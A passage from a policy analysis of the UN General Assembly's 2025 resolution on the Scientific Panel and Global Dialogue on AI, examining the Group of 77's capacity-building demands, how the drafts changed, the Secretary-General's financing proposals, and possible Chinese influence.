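The first two are close to what the Group had been saying since January 2025. The third is harder to call a convergence because the Group, the largest bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights in its statement, although that does not mean its members oppose them. The fourth gives the UN a prominent role, as the Group wanted, but does not put states in charge.

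States did not negotiate the summary, which "reduces its political weight", according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. Governments did not accept the four points simply by attending the meeting. Civil society groups were still fairly positive about it. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* called the meeting "a welcome beginning" and recommended changes for the second one.

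### New York in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside the UN's annual forum on science, technology and innovation. The UN reports that the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as co-chairs on 16 October 2026. Saint Kitts and Nevis, like El Salvador, belongs to the Group of 77.

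Williams and Cha have a harder job than their predecessors because paragraph 8 requires them to seek agreement among governments. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the high-level review is scheduled for September 2027, which leaves them about four months after the New York meeting. The first co-chairs acknowledged in their summary that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Much the same disagreements led negotiators to drop the declaration in 2025. The resolution does not specify what the co-chairs should send to the review if governments cannot agree.

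## What did the Group obtain on capacity-building and the AI divide?

When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the Group named capacity-building as its first priority. The Group obtained fuller wording on it than Rev2 had offered, and a rule that donations must be public. It did not obtain new UN money, fellowships or a dedicated office, and the largest pledges since then were made outside the resolution.

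### The argument about the AI divide

At the first consultation, on 17 January 2025, Iraq said for the Group of 77 that many developing countries, especially the poorest, lack connectivity, infrastructure and skills, which leaves them with "different levels of readiness" to benefit from AI. Even when a new AI system is freely available, countries with good networks and trained engineers can put it to work quickly, while those without them fall further behind. The Group therefore wanted the Panel and the Dialogue to help governments use AI for development, and by March it was asking that both bodies stay focused on that goal.

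UN figures support the basic claim. In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres reported to the Assembly that 59% of member states, and 84% of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024. A strategy is only a rough measure of capacity, though, and Guterres noted that many countries with one had no clear plan for carrying it out.

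In July 2026 the Panel warned that poorer nations risk being unable to build, inspect or audit the AI systems they depend on, as The Next Web (2026) reported. In a later brief, summarized in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel found that AI systems perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. Access alone can therefore leave a country's people with a worse and less safe product than English speakers get.

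### What the Group asked for

Iraq presented four main requests in two statements. On 19 February, the Group of 77 asked that the Panel be able to summarize existing research and also commission studies where developing countries lacked knowledge. It also suggested a "dedicated office" to coordinate the UN's work on AI and make capacity-building more systematic.

On 14 March, the Group of 77 asked that the Panel promote capacity-building through fellowships or training programmes, partly to prepare more people from developing countries to take part in work like the Panel's. It cited the IPCC's scholarships and similar programmes at IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. The Group also wanted all member states to be able to see how the Panel and the Dialogue were funded.

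The Group pressed harder for capacity-building through the Panel, which it "strongly" emphasized, than for an office, which it said only "could" coordinate efforts. In March, its members were still discussing the secretariat among themselves.

Iraq's request for new studies briefly looked likely to succeed. Nine days after Iraq made it, the United Nations published the elements paper, in which the co-facilitators proposed that the Panel "initiate targeted research on capacity-building gaps". By Rev1, according to CADE, the co-facilitators had limited the Panel's assessments to existing research.

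### From "capacity gaps" to paragraph 9

The wording on capacity-building in the Dialogue also shrank at first. The zero draft called for participants to share capacity-building programmes, according to CADE, and Rev1 added identifying gaps. The United Nations text of Rev2 mentions only "capacity gaps", in a list of subjects for discussion.

The co-facilitators wrote in their covering letter, published by the United Nations, that they had based Rev2 partly on edits proposed by member states. Some governments may have wanted less on capacity-building, or the co-facilitators may have been shortening the text.

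By 17 June, the Group had said it could not support the draft. Global Partners Digital reported that the Group wanted institutional arrangements that prioritised helping developing countries shape their own AI policies, laws and regulations. The Group also objected to the role the draft gave governments, so capacity-building was probably only part of why it refused.

Rev3 followed a week later. Its paragraph 4(b) now covered access to AI applications and help for developing countries with high-performance computing, the powerful machines needed for large AI models. The co-facilitators also added paragraph 9, on assistance from UN agencies, and a requirement to publish voluntary contributions. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* listed the agencies' larger role and funding transparency among the main changes.

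This sequence is consistent with pressure from the Group but does not prove that the Group caused the changes. The talks were closed, and the public record does not show who proposed the new wording. Other governments may also have supported it. They had all accepted AI capacity-building as a goal in the Global Digital Compact, and a text that relied on existing programmes would cost donors little.

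The co-facilitators then weakened paragraph 9. Under Rev3, the Assembly would have decided that the work of the Panel and the Dialogue "shall contribute" to capacity-building alongside UN agencies. In Rev4, published on 17 July, the Assembly only "stresses" that their work will contribute and "encourages" the agencies to take it into account. The Group lost less than it may seem, because the "shall" in Rev3 applied to the work of the Panel and the Dialogue and did not clearly require anything of the agencies. The Assembly kept the Rev4 version almost word for word.

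### What the final paragraphs require

The table sets out who is supposed to act under each of the four provisions in the UN General Assembly text.

| Paragraph | Who would act | What they would do | Verb | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4(b) | Participants in the Dialogue | Discuss capacity gaps, access to applications and computing skills | None of its own | Refers to existing UN and multi-stakeholder mechanisms |
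| 9 | UN agencies, funds and programmes | Consider the work of the Panel and the Dialogue in their own capacity-building | "Encourages" | Their own mandates and resources |
| 10 | Secretary-General | Arrange secretariat support for the two bodies | "Requests" | Existing resources and mandates |
| 11 | States, companies, foundations and other donors | Support the two bodies, including with travel for participants from developing countries | "Encourages" | Voluntary contributions, made public |

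Only paragraph 10 gives an instruction, and it concerns staff for the Panel and the Dialogue rather than help for countries. "Within existing resources" means that the Secretariat has to take staff time from other tasks or look for donations. Panel members are unpaid, according to the United Nations call for candidates. Unpaid work is easier for a professor at a rich university to accept than for a researcher whose institution cannot spare the time.

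The list of activities in paragraph 9 ends with "tailored assistance", the closest the Assembly came to promising countries practical help. But each agency decides how much to offer and pays for it from its own budget, and an agency could comply with the paragraph by reading the Panel's report without changing anything it does.

Paragraph 11 largely meets the Group's request for transparent funding. Governments should be able to see, for example, whether an AI company is paying for a Panel that assesses its products. The rule covers donations but not what the Secretariat spends from its regular budget.

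The resolution does not include the fellowships or the dedicated office. It also does not give the Panel the power to commission studies, since the Panel's task under paragraph 1 is to synthesize and analyse existing research. UN agencies could still carry out such studies under paragraph 9, which mentions "research, mapping and analysis", if they found the money.

The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, describes informing and improving capacity-building as part of the Panel's mandate. This is a generous reading, because the Assembly did not include capacity-building in its list of the Panel's tasks in paragraph 1 and only stressed the connection in paragraph 9. Still, nothing in the text prevents the Panel from studying the subject.

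### Resources or shared knowledge?

At the adoption on 26 August, Iraq said the Group had been flexible but that this did not mean it was willing to give up its core priorities. The Group put "robust and inclusive capacity-building provisions" first, ahead of nominations to the Panel, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and a strong intergovernmental framework. It still joined the consensus and called the result balanced.

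Denmark, speaking for the European Union, saw capacity-building differently, saying the two bodies would themselves build countries' capacity through "shared knowledge, common understanding and pooled experiences", according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. It expected developing countries to benefit in particular.

The EU has a point, because a ministry with few specialists can use an independent assessment to decide which systems to buy or what to regulate. The Panel's November brief also lists expertise and effective institutions alongside computing power among a country's needs. But even with a good assessment, a country would still need money for a data centre and training for the engineers who run it. The EU's version of capacity-building requires no new spending beyond the two bodies, so donor governments can accept it easily. The final text is closer to the EU's view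 than to the Group's.

### The Secretary-General's financing options

In a separate process under the Compact, governments had asked Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building, and he submitted them on 2 July 2025 as report A/79/966. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* marks this milestone as completed, although it required only the report. Negotiators had a costed proposal before Rev4 appeared, but neither Rev4 nor the resolution mentions it.

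Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. It would mainly help countries in the lowest of five tiers of AI development, which typically have unreliable connectivity, few experts and little computing power. Over two to four years, a group of these countries would each acquire basic skills, data, computing power and models, and a national strategy. The United Nations counts 92 states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. Split equally among them, the fund would give each about $11 million to $33 million. That might pay for training and a modest computing centre, but not for building advanced models.

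Governments and foundations would provide most of the money. Guterres also suggested several less usual sources:

- technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions
- donors could back bonds with long-term pledges, as they have for vaccines, so that countries receive the money sooner
- creditors could cancel debt in return for equivalent spending on AI capacity

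Platforms would need $2 trillion in transactions to raise $1 billion at the highest rate, and $10 trillion at the lowest. Guterres compared the idea to the airline ticket charge that supports the health agency Unitaid, which has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006. At that pace, roughly $130 million a year, a similar scheme would take more than seven years to reach even the bottom of his range.

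He also proposed a platform where funders could coordinate their plans and a way to match countries with offers of computing time or training. He did so partly because many earlier announcements had not identified the source of the money. African leaders, for example, had resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund. Guterres warned that even if the fund covered every African country, recent funding announcements might still leave out 48 vulnerable states elsewhere.

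### Iraq's statements in autumn 2025

After the adoption, Iraq used the Group's statements to ask for things the resolution had not provided. At a science and technology event on 16 September, the Group called for technology transfer on "preferential and concessional terms", open AI models and more investment in infrastructure and training. At the launch of the Dialogue on 25 September, it welcomed Guterres's financing report and asked for affordable finance, technology transfer and fair access to data. It also wanted more cooperation among developing countries, including cooperation supported by richer partners.

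On 10 October, in the General Assembly's committee on economic and development questions, the Group of 77 asked for sustained funding for science and technology and for development bank reforms that would make cheap loans easier to get. It did not mention AI. For many of its members, a lack of finance for AI is part of a wider shortage of affordable credit, which neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can do much about.

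### Money and programmes by late 2026

Guterres was still seeking money for the fund in February 2026. According to the United Nations text of his speech at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he set a target of $3 billion, the top of his original range, and said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) also reported the appeal. The fund does not appear to have started operating by early December.

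A network for sharing expertise had made more progress. According to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, Saudi Arabia and Kenya had called for the network during the General Assembly, and 14 countries had nominated institutions by the time of the summit. They included Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Rwanda and Senegal, but not Iraq. Such a network can organize training and exchanges but does not replace a fund.

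Separately, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) are seeking larger sums through the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which they launched in Nairobi in February. In October, UNDP (2026) described a visit to the bank's headquarters to move the initiative "from launch to delivery". It will start with five countries, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026), but the partners still have to raise the money.

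In September, the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to improve access to AI, as AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026) reported. The pledge equals the minimum Guterres had proposed for the fund. But a private foundation chooses its own projects, while his plan would have given recipients representatives on the fund's steering committee.

The resolution itself has mostly contributed discussion and advice. The first full Dialogue, in July 2026, had a theme on "Bridging AI divides", led by a minister from Trinidad and Tobago and the head of DiploFoundation, a training organization, according to the United Nations' *Thematic Co-Leads for the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

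The Panel's brief on capacity-building followed in November. According to the UN Innovation Network, the Panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing the most advanced models, and that specialized applications have already helped in health and agriculture. It did not recommend a single path for every country. The brief comes closest to the studies the Group had requested and could help a government choose where to spend a limited budget, but it provides no funding.

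### China's role in the Group

China may have used the bloc to advance its own model of AI governance. It favours a strong role for governments in regulating technology, and the Group wanted states to lead the Dialogue and choose the Panel's leadership.

There is some evidence of Chinese influence. China sponsored the Assembly's July 2024 resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building (78/311). The Assembly recalls that resolution in the preamble of the 2025 resolution, and paragraph 9 closely follows the earlier resolution's title. In September 2025, the Group defended "digital sovereignty" and rejected unilateral coercive measures that restrict access to technology, which also suits China in its dispute with the United States over advanced chips.

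China has also courted developing countries through channels outside the Group. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization launched in July 2026 with 29 signatories. Even if all of them belonged to the Group, they would be only about a fifth of its members, so backing the Group's position in 2025 did not necessarily mean following China.

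Other members had their own reasons to want state-led governance. A small country without large AI companies has the same vote as the United States in the General Assembly, but little influence in a forum where companies have a major role. Cuba and Iran, both Group members, have objected to sanctions for decades. In June 2025, Global Partners Digital criticized the Group's focus on states but did not single out China.

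The capacity-building requests are even harder to attribute to China. China has little need for UN fellowships, and public reporting of donations would reveal its own contributions as well as those of Western donors. Its financial interests also differ from those of the Group's poorest members, which would have priority for help from a global fund, while China would be more likely to be asked to pay into it. China probably supported the Group's demands for state control, but no public document shows that it proposed them.
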